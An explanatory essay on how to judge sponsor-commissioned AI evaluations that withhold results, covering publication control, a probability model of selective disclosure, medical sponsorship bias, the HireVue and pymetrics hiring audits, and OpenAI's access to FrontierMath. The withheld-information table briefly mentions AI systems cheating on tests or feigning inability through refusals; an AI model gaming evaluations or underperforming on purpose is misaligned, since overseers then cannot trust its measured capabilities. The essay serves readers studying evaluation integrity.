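# How to judge the credibility of sponsor-commissioned AI evaluations that withhold detailed results

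## What a reader can infer when the details are withheld

An AI evaluation is a set of tests of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers run many of these tests themselves and publish results in a system card, a report released around the same time as the model. They also bring in non-profit research groups, commercial auditors, academics and public institutes, as do employers who buy AI products and governments that want to know what a new model makes possible. An evaluation by any organisation other than the developer is a third-party evaluation, even if the developer arranged it.

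The public usually sees only part of the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how outsiders assess the most capable models and found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, leave out details of method, and sometimes do not name the evaluator. The contracts behind the work are almost always confidential. Several of the survey's authors work for evaluation organisations, so they would gain from a bigger market for audits, but they also have first-hand knowledge of unpublished arrangements.

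Readers often see an evaluator's conclusion, such as that a model poses low risk, without the questions, answers and internal records behind it. Investors are in a similar position when they read an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing the ledgers. The value of such an opinion depends on who had power over it, what is missing, and how that report, rather than another, came to be public.

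### Who holds which job

An evaluation involves at least six jobs: paying for it, granting access to the system and any internal data, designing the tests, writing up the findings, approving the text for publication, and reading the text to make a decision based on it. The sponsor is the party, usually the developer, that arranges the evaluation and provides the money, access or data it needs. The evaluator is the person or organisation that carries out the evaluation and states the findings. A reader can know who the sponsor and evaluator are without knowing who designed the tests or approved the text.

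*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) recommends that AI auditors borrow their terms for the parties involved from ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use when giving independent opinions on matters other than past financial accounts. The standard defines a responsible party, who owns the thing under examination; a measurer, who measures it against criteria; an engaging party, who commissions the work; a practitioner, who gives the independent opinion; and intended users, who rely on that opinion. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a regulator might both commission a report and be its main reader, and a developer can be the responsible party, measurer and engaging party.

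The standard also allows the practitioner either to take new measurements or to check someone else's. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company used the second approach when it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat its experiments, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results and recommend changes, some of which it adopted. This gives readers an outside opinion of OpenAI's own tests, which has some value, but no results from tests that outsiders ran.

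Brown's list doesn't include anyone whose job is to approve the opinion before it comes out, but AI evaluations often have such a person. Publication control is any right of the sponsor to approve, delay, edit, redact or stop what the evaluator publishes. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI made public, evaluators must submit any publication for written approval, and both their work product and the contract terms are OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it links to reports by three evaluators that came out afterwards. Those reports show that evaluators can get approval, but they don't show how many drafts OpenAI changed or refused, if any.

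Access to models may matter more than payment, although readers ask about payment first. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the results. Brundage and colleagues regard keeping payment independent of results as necessary but too weak, since an evaluator may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable finding. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to test the next unreleased model.

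The label "external" means little when one party controls enough of an evaluation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes early audits in which the developer picked the assessor, paid for the work, defined its scope and might be able to veto negative results. It draws on *Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022), which lists nondisclosure agreements, financial conflicts and competition for business as the factors most likely to compromise auditors hired by technology companies. An evaluator in such an arrangement can truthfully claim to have run the tests and written the whole report, so that claim alone doesn't show that the evaluation was independent.

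### What can go missing, and why

Seven kinds of information can disappear between the evaluation and the reader.

| Withheld | What the reader loses |
|---|---|
| The fact that the evaluation took place | Any reason to ask about the result |
| Its scope: which version of the system, which risks, how much time and access | A way to tell whether "no problem found" covers the problem at issue |
| Test items, the individual questions or tasks | A judgement of whether the tests suit the conclusion |
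| Raw outputs, including transcripts of what the system received and did | A chance to catch bad grading, cheating by the system, or refusals that look like inability |
| Scores | The size of an effect, its uncertainty, and comparison with other systems |
| Reasoning | The steps from evidence to conclusion, and the assumptions along the way |
| Disagreements | Knowledge that the sponsor, or part of the evaluation team, disputed a finding |

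Sponsors and evaluators have four usual reasons for withholding details. One is to protect trade secrets, since a test report can reveal how a developer built its model or what it plans to release. Another is to prevent misuse, because a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs an answer key, which may itself help someone who wants the weapon.

One reason for withholding details that is specific to testing is to prevent contamination, a model's exposure to test items or answers before the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a model trained on a benchmark's contents, or even only on its format, may score higher than it would on unseen material. The Network suggests keeping the questions, the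 answers or both private. Evaluators may need to keep them from the developer as well. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on an evaluator's data.

The last reason for withholding details is to avoid embarrassment, though nobody says so. Brundage and colleagues observe that press criticism of reported safety incidents gives developers a motive to obscure information and evaluators a motive to soften it. They accept that some details should stay private, but judge that the legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining the gaps in current reporting. The table partly supports this. Contamination and danger are good reasons to withhold test items and many transcripts, but hardly ever to hide that an evaluation took place, who did it, what it covered, or that the parties disagreed about it. Trade secrecy can be used to withhold more, and a sponsor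 that is only embarrassed can cite it as easily as one with real secrets to protect.

Below, "selective disclosure" means publishing only some results, chosen after the results are in. The term has a more approving sense in a paper summarised by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. In that paper, its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure", meaning withholding hazardous datasets and methods of defeating safeguards.

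### What selective disclosure does to a favourable report

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, 200 have a serious flaw. An evaluation correctly flags 70% of the flawed systems and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

Start with a sponsor who commissions one evaluation and publishes it whatever it finds. Of the 200 flawed systems, 140 get an unfavourable report and 60 slip through with a favourable one. Of the 800 sound systems, 80 get a false alarm and 720 a favourable report. That makes 780 favourable reports, 60 of them about flawed systems, and 60/780 is 7.7%. Written as probabilities, by Bayes' rule:

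P(flaw | favourable) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 0.08

One honest favourable report has brought the chance of a flaw down from 20% to about 8%.

Now suppose the sponsor commissions three evaluations, whose errors are independent, and publishes a single favourable report if it receives at least one. A flawed system produces no favourable report only if all three evaluators catch the flaw, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The other 65.7% of flawed systems, about 131 of the 200, receive at least one. A sound system fails to receive one only if all three evaluators raise false alarms, which has probability 0.001, so about 799 of the 800 succeed. The chance that a system with a published favourable report is flawed is then 131.4 / (131.4 + 799.2), or about 14%, compared with 8% when the sponsor commissions only one evaluation, even though the published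 report may be word for word the same. With ten evaluations the chance is 19.5%, close to the 20% of all systems that are flawed, so the reader learns almost nothing from the favourable report. A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score inflates that score in the same way.

The 14% is an average over the possible results of the two unpublished reports, which the sponsor knows and the reader does not. The chance of a flaw is under 1% if both reports were also favourable, and 80% if both were unfavourable.

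Silence can also be informative, provided readers know that the sponsor commissioned exactly one evaluation and publishes only favourable ones. If nothing appears, the report was unfavourable. Of the 220 unfavourable reports, 140 are about flawed systems and 80 are false alarms, so the probability that the system is flawed is 140/220, or about 64%, more than triple the reader's earlier estimate.

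Readers can draw this inference from silence only if they know that the sponsor commissioned an evaluation. Usually they don't know, and silence may mean only that nobody tested the system. The table keeps the same 1,000 systems and varies only the probability that the sponsor commissioned an evaluation.

| Chance that an evaluation took place | Flawed systems with no report | Sound systems with no report | Chance of a flaw, given silence |
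|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 194 | 728 | 21% |
| 50% | 170 | 440 | 28% |
| 90% | 146 | 152 | 49% |
| 100% | 140 | 80 | 64% |

In the top row, 900 of the 1,000 systems have no published result because nobody tested them, and only 22 because their sponsors are withholding bad results, so a missing result moves the reader's estimate by one percentage point. A sponsor that wants to keep its options open therefore gains more from hiding the evaluation than from hiding the result. A right of silent exit, which lets a sponsor leave an evaluation without the public learning that it took part, is valuable for this reason. Announcing the evaluation beforehand puts readers in the situation shown in the bottom row. Preregistration goes further. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes it as settling the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before testing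 begins. If the evaluator publishes that plan, readers can later see what is missing.

The model is crude in at least two ways. First, it assumes that a sponsor is equally likely to order an evaluation whether or not the system is flawed. A sponsor that suspects trouble may choose not to commission one, so silence deserves more suspicion than the table implies. Second, the model takes the 70% and 10% figures as given, but in a real case an expert would need the withheld details to help estimate them. If poor access meant that the evaluator caught only 30% of flaws, a single favourable report, honestly published, would leave a 16% chance of a flaw, which is higher than for the selective sponsor with three good evaluations.

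### Sponsorship bias in medical research

Third-party AI evaluations are too few, and their terms too private, for anyone to measure how sponsorship biases them. Sponsorship is easier to study in medicine, which has thousands of trials, most of which declare who paid. The best summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It collected papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies paid for in other ways. The search ran up to 2015 and the review included 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

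Company-sponsored studies more often found that the product worked than independently funded studies did (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, 25 papers). At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. Company-sponsored studies also more often reached favourable overall conclusions (risk ratio 1.34, 1.19 to 1.51, 29 papers). The data on side effects were too limited to settle the question (risk ratio 1.37, 0.64 to 2.93, four papers). Lundh and colleagues graded the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for side effects.

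To find the cause, they then compared the two groups of studies on the standard checks for bias. The groups did not differ on most of these, including how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they reported outcomes selectively. The company-sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. The authors concluded that industry bias exists and that the standard checks do not explain it. The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research* gives their list of less visible ways bias can enter: how the sponsor frames the question and shapes the study's design, conduct and analysis.

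Readers of a journal article can rarely tell which of those routes was open to the sponsor, even when the article discloses its funding. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials of statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). Of these, 95 declared industry funding, but only 20 of the 95 described the sponsor's role, and one of those 20 declared that the sponsor had no part in design and analysis. Publishing the protocol may not help much either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials with a publicly available protocol favoured the sponsor about as often as those without one, though few trials lacked one, and the figures include no trials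 without industry funding.

The direction of the medical finding probably carries over to AI, because a developer that sponsors an evaluation has the same stake in the answer as a drug company and much the same means of influencing it. The size of the effect does not carry over, so multiplying an AI result by 1.27 would be a mistake. The medical comparison is observational, so some of the gap could come from companies backing the products most likely to work. It also combines trials that companies ran themselves with trials they only paid for, and the former resemble a system card more than a third-party evaluation. AI evaluators can also face pressure in the other direction, since some rely partly on philanthropy, and an evaluator whose donors worry about AI has a reason to find danger.

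In company-sponsored medical studies, the conclusions agreed with the results less often than in other studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) based on six papers. A doctor who distrusts a conclusion can check it against the results, but someone who has only the conclusion of an AI evaluation can't, and the conclusion is the part most open to a generous reading. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019), in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, advise people who have only conflicted reviews to read the conclusions sceptically and appraise the methods. If an evaluation's methods are also withheld, the reader has to appraise the arrangement between the sponsor and the evaluator instead.

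### Questions to put to each case

A reader can learn who had the power to stop publication from the contract or a plain statement about its terms, but not from a press release that calls the evaluation "independent". The power to delay publication matters too, because a warning is much less useful after the model has been released.

An evaluator's access and time determine the detection rate, which is 70% in the example. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access: sending a system queries and reading its replies; seeing part of its working, such as its written reasoning; examining the model's internal parameters; and reading training data, internal documents and logs. They also report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes get only days.

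Readers can accept an omission when the report says what it leaves out, such as questions about pathogens. They have more reason for doubt when they can't tell how much is missing from the part of the argument that supports the conclusion.

An assurance that redactions were harmless is more credible from an evaluator who read the full text and was free to object than from the sponsor, which had a motive to make them. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company publishes only a summary of an audit, the auditor should attest that the summary is fair.

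Outsiders can sometimes check a good deal. They can rerun a public test on a released model, compare two evaluators' findings, or see whether the published scores support the stated conclusion. Even then, the model on sale may differ from the version the evaluator tested, and outsiders have few ways of finding out.

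## HireVue and pymetrics: two paid audits of hiring software

HireVue and pymetrics sell software that helps employers decide which job applicants to interview. HireVue scores recorded video interviews and short games. Pymetrics has applicants play twelve games and compares their play with that of the employer's best staff. In 2020 each company paid outsiders to check its software for bias, and each later cited the result publicly.

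Both audits relied on the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines. The rule divides a group's pass rate at a selection step by the pass rate of the group that passes most often. A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, which means that an apparently neutral procedure puts the group at a disadvantage. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio for women is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93, well above 0.8.

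### What the auditors examined at HireVue

HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for her criticism of predictive algorithms. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the audit took place in April and May 2020 and covered only one use of one product, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, including students. The software scored each candidate on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability. Top-ranked candidates advanced to an in-person interview, bottom-ranked candidates were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

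ORCAA left out custom assessments, which HireVue builds for individual employers to predict results such as sales. It also warned that the case it studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

Most of the audit consisted of conversations. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, one of its clients, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software might fail, and then worked out remedies with the company. This process found at least one real problem, which was that the share of videos HireVue set aside for human scoring because they contained too little speech, about 5% overall, differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue started scoring these answers by algorithm, which reportedly closed the gap, but ORCAA relied on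 the company's own account of the state of its remedies.

The statistical evidence is thinner. ORCAA describes how HireVue tests for adverse impact, including minimum sample sizes, but reports no ratio for any actual assessment. It still concludes that HireVue ensures "every assessment" meets the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age, a broad claim to base on one use case.

The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that ORCAA did not look at HireVue's code or training data. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told the outlet that the company had not restricted access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on the people affected. O'Neil said she could not comment, so readers have only the sponsor's explanation of why the auditor did not examine the code or data.

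### What HireVue announced

In its announcement of 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted the audit as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." ORCAA's report was about HireVue's ready-made assessments, and the original sentence begins "The assessments". Replacing "The" with "[HireVue]" made the finding sound as if it applied to all the company's assessments.

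The next sentence of the announcement did name the early-career assessment, as HireVue later pointed out in its defence. But it described the assessment as "a representative use case", although ORCAA had warned that it might not be representative. Zuloaga defended the description, telling The Markup that HireVue and ORCAA had picked a case that overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. ORCAA said it had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case that would raise hard questions about fairness.

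Readers who wanted to check ORCAA's audit had to get the report from HireVue, and ORCAA's own website directed them there (Appel, 2021, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*). The report was eight pages long, and readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could open it, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, wrote in Fast Company that he'd had to agree not to share the document in any way and so could not quote the relevant passages.

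Engler's article, which Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, argued that the audit did not support a claim that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. The audit had not examined the assessments that drew most of the criticism, which analysed faces or predicted job performance. HireVue said in the same announcement that it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments, although some older ones still used it. A casual reader could easily have concluded that the auditors had cleared the facial analysis too.

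HireVue replied that it had been transparent because it had made the report publicly available. People could read the report, but the download terms kept critics from publishing its wording, which was the clearest evidence against the announcement.

### The pymetrics audit and its contract

Christo Wilson and his colleagues at Northeastern University audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020. Wilson's page *Algorithm Audits* links to the contract, the budget, the final report and an agreement in which he promised not to work for a competitor.

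Northeastern University's publicly available *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* gave pymetrics some control over publication of the audit. The company paid the university $104,465 in three instalments and got 30 days to review anything the auditors planned to publish. It could have proprietary information removed and delay publication by up to another 30 days to file a patent, but it could not otherwise edit the text or restrict the results. If the findings were negative, pymetrics could begin repairs and have the university describe them in the publication.

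The contract also lets readers check the auditors' description of it. The summary of *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the final report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes all payments as "made up-front", but the contract set the last instalment for up to 30 days after the work ended. The body of the report explains that all the money arrived before pymetrics received the findings. This timing is what matters, because it meant the company could not hold back a payment over a bad result.

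The auditors saw source code, internal manuals and the working files from seven completed client projects, one of them with its full data. Pymetrics picked five of the seven at random, and the auditors assumed it was acting in good faith. The auditors kept their tests secret from the company, though the published work plan had already mentioned training data made up entirely of white men. They set out to answer five questions.

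| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as documented? | Read the source code | Yes, for two gender groups and five racial and ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or gender as an input? | Traced the data used in training | No, only in the bias check afterwards |
| Can a client's skewed data get a biased model past the check? | Fed the system manipulated data | No attack worked |
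| Can a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? | Examined the release procedure | The code would not prevent it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer give reasonable protection |
| Does filling in missing game data distort the check? | Compared seven ways of filling the gaps | Pymetrics' method was the least accurate, but the model still passed |

A note in the report explains that, at the company's request, the auditors removed a section on how pymetrics trains its models. The note refers readers to the contract and to a less detailed description in a peer-reviewed paper. The report still includes the methods and results of all five tests.

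That paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), has eight authors, four of them pymetrics employees. A footnote states that the employees did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. On one point, though, the paper is more favourable to pymetrics than the auditors' own report. The auditors had retrained the model using other ways of filling in missing data. In their report, one alternative produced the "fairest" model, though it recognised fewer of the client's strong performers than the original did (68% against 75%). Another was about as fair as the original and recognised slightly more (77%). The joint paper states that no alternative outperformed the original on fairness or predictive performance, and omits the figures for brevity. The difference is small and could be the result of hasty shortening, but readers can spot it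 only because the auditors also published a report that they wrote alone.

### Narrow scope and paid auditors

The main objection to the pymetrics audit is how much it left out. The auditors agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups, such as Black women. They also did not study whether the games predict job performance, or audit models customised for particular clients or the company's yearly checks on models already in use. A system could therefore pass and still be a poor way to choose staff. Frida Polli, the chief executive of pymetrics, told HR Brew that a validation study was under review for publication (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022).

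The other objection is that pymetrics paid for its audit. The auditors answered that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would work for nothing. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler notes that both companies paid their auditors, but that the more thorough audit came from academics with other means of support. That is consistent with the worry about financial dependence, but two cases can't settle it, because the auditors also differed in training and method. Engler also faults the pymetrics audit for not disclosing bias statistics for finished models. The audit report does chart the ratio, but for only one model.

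The two audits differ most in whether a reader can trace a public claim back to a test. HireVue's claim that its assessments "work as advertised" comes from a sentence in ORCAA's report, but ORCAA describes no test of its own that would establish it. According to the Wall Street Journal's *AI Could Cut Hiring Biases as Companies Make Push to Find Workers* (2022), Polli said that Northeastern's experts had audited pymetrics' algorithms to ensure that they don't inadvertently discriminate. A reader can find the five tests in the audit report, though they support a narrower claim, that pymetrics checked its standard models against the four-fifths rule before releasing them and that the check worked. Outsiders still can't rerun the tests because the code and data remain private.

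### When New York made publication compulsory

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to fill a job in the city must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post on its website a summary that includes the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants, and the selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The impact ratio is calculated as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

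Both companies commissioned new audits. HireVue (2023) hired DCI Consulting Group and promised to post the results on its website. BABL AI (2023) audited pymetrics's own bias-testing claims and the documents behind them. The media company Paramount posted the summary of that audit in its role as an employer.

A published ratio can still hide disparities, because the city's rules allow an audit to combine data from several employers. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, 60 men and 40 women pass, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. For the second job, the numbers are reversed, so the ratio for men is 0.67. Both jobs fail the four-fifths test. When the data are combined, 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women pass, so the ratio is 1.0.

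Pymetrics pooled applicants across all employers and positions and found no disparities large enough to raise legal concerns, according to Fortune (2026). A team led by Stanford researchers then analysed 1,746 positions separately and found adverse impact in 10.62% of them, or about 185. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports that the data covered about 4 million applications from 3.4 million people.

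The Northeastern audit could be entirely correct and this result could still occur. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that pymetrics tested each standard model on a reference group of past players before release. They warned that this group might not resemble the applicants for a given job, and said they had been unable to audit its make-up directly. Pymetrics relied on later checks of models in use to catch such mismatches, but the audit did not cover those checks.

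Most of the New York employers checked for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) had published none of the required documents. Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The study could not show that the other 373 employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached in another way. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that definition, and outsiders can't see how a recruiter weighs a score. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may use one as a minor factor, or may be ignoring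 the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and it is an example of the difficulty with interpreting silence described earlier.

The same discretion makes the published audits harder to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be mostly fair by that measure, but an employer with a bad result could also decide that its tool fell outside the law and post nothing.

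The New York State Comptroller found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the city agency responsible for enforcement, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints, although it could have asked employers how they used their tools. It received two complaints in the law's first two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

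## FrontierMath and LMArena: privileged access behind benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models by score. On two of the most quoted benchmarks, some developers had advantages that most readers did not know about. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and could see most of the answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, developers could privately test many versions of a model before the public saw a score for one of them. Readers may not suspect such advantages when an outside organisation runs the benchmark, because every model faces the same test and a number is harder to spin than a sentence.

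### How readers learned who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath in November 2024. It had paid mathematicians to write original problems and keep them secret. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The answer is often a single whole number, which a computer can check.

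On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of the problems. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The same day, Epoch posted a new version of its paper on the benchmark, with a line thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch drew attention to the change in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Epoch had told contractors not to email the problems or put them into online editors, and had them sign nondisclosure agreements to prevent leaks. The contractor believed most contractors had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the test.

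Epoch AI then explained the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch requested that permission before the November launch but got it only ahead of the o3 announcement.

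OpenAI could therefore control whether its sponsorship was disclosed, but not whether the results were published. These terms were less restrictive than those in the OpenAI contract excerpts described earlier, which require evaluators to submit any publication for approval. Still, for about six weeks readers had no reason to ask whether a sponsor could see the test, and the secrecy ended on the day OpenAI announced a record score.

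Epoch could have told its contributors more than it did. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, replied to the contractor's post that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who funded the work and that OpenAI had access to the problems. But Epoch later acknowledged that the contract allowed it to tell all the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told only some of them, without naming the company. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported that six contributors had not known of OpenAI's exclusive access, and that most of them were unsure they would have taken part if they had.

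Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. In *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that OpenAI being the only AI company with access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models".

### The promise not to train on the problems

Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on FrontierMath. Several people on the forum urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One of the benchmark's contributors doubted that this would help much, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its word, and developers often train on test material without noticing. Another commenter replied that breaking a written promise would at least carry more legal risk.

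The promise also didn't cover using the problems to choose which models to develop. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can try dozens of experimental models on it and develop the ones that score best. This fits the company's choices to the test, even though none of those models has trained on the problems. Commenters considered this more valuable to a developer than a score for a finished model, because it shows which ideas are working early enough to act on them. An OpenAI employee said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all. That statement covers more than the promise did, but outsiders can't check it either.

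Epoch's remedy was a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Besiroglu initially described this set as if it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. So when OpenAI announced its score, Epoch could not test whether access had helped. Glazer personally believed the score was accurate but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" before running its own test, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

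### Why o3 scored 25% in December and 10% in April

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch tested it and on 18 April reported a score of about 10%, less than half what OpenAI had announced. The gap has at least three innocent explanations, which can be true together, although anyone who already distrusted the arrangement could take it as proof of cheating.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, said the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested, tuned for chat and product use. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* also quotes the foundation as saying that every released version used less computing power than the tested one.

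OpenAI also gave its model more computing power for each problem. A model usually solves more problems if it can reason for longer, or make many attempts and choose the most common answer. OpenAI said when it announced the 25% score that it had used "aggressive" settings of this kind. It had also published a lower score, which matched Epoch's later result. Epoch added that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts.

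The two tests also used different problems. OpenAI used the 180 that existed in November 2024, while Epoch used a set of 290 from February 2025. This could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If all 180 stayed in the larger set and the model solved none of the 110 new problems, it would still score 45/290, or about 16%.

The extra computing power and the change of model therefore probably explain much of the gap, and OpenAI's own lower score supports this. The difference can be explained without misconduct. However, Epoch's result did not confirm the 25%, because Epoch never tested the system that achieved it. The public could not use that system, and few people who remembered "25%" would have remembered the settings behind it.

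### Whether access helped later models

Epoch was eventually able to use the held-out problems to check directly whether OpenAI's models had an advantage. If the models had learned from the solutions, they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out ones. Epoch has published this comparison for several models. Tiers 1–3 are the original problems, and Tier 4 is a later set of especially hard problems that OpenAI also paid for.

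| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the GPT-5.2 figures and describes them as "no evidence of over-fitting". Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the other figures and reports that neither difference for GPT-5.4 is statistically significant.

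The Tier 4 results are the opposite of what we would expect from cheating. The Tiers 1–3 result is harder to interpret because Epoch held back the solutions to only 53 of those 290 problems. With so few, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the data are consistent with no advantage or with a 20-point advantage. The comparison also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard. Scores from a model whose developer had seen neither group would help test that.

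OpenAI has the text of all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and lacks only the solutions to the 53 held-out problems, so in principle it could hire mathematicians to solve them. Epoch withheld both the text and the solutions of 20 of the 48 problems in Tier 4.

OpenAI's access has not kept it in first place. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a corrected version of Tier 4, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anthropic had no special access, so a developer could reach the top without it, though OpenAI's models might have scored lower without theirs.

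### Who can see the problems today

OpenAI still has access to part of FrontierMath that no other developer has. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset, and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement for details. Epoch released this corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Outsiders had little chance of catching these errors while the problems were secret. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, of which 12 are public. The counts of solutions OpenAI can see, 237 in Tiers 1–3 and 28 in Tier 4, date from before the correction.

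Epoch now discloses much more than it did in 2024. It told the mathematicians it invited to a 2025 meeting on Tier 4 that OpenAI was paying and would have access to most of the problems. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* states near the top that Google commissioned the study and that Epoch kept editorial control. Epoch also disclosed that xAI had paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, that there was no nondisclosure agreement, and that Epoch publishes all results, good or bad.

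Sevilla promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, name their funders at release and give AI companies equal access. One of Epoch's newer benchmarks, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, tests models on 68 problems that no mathematician had solved as of August 2026, so there was no answer key to share with a sponsor.

### How Arena turns votes into a rating

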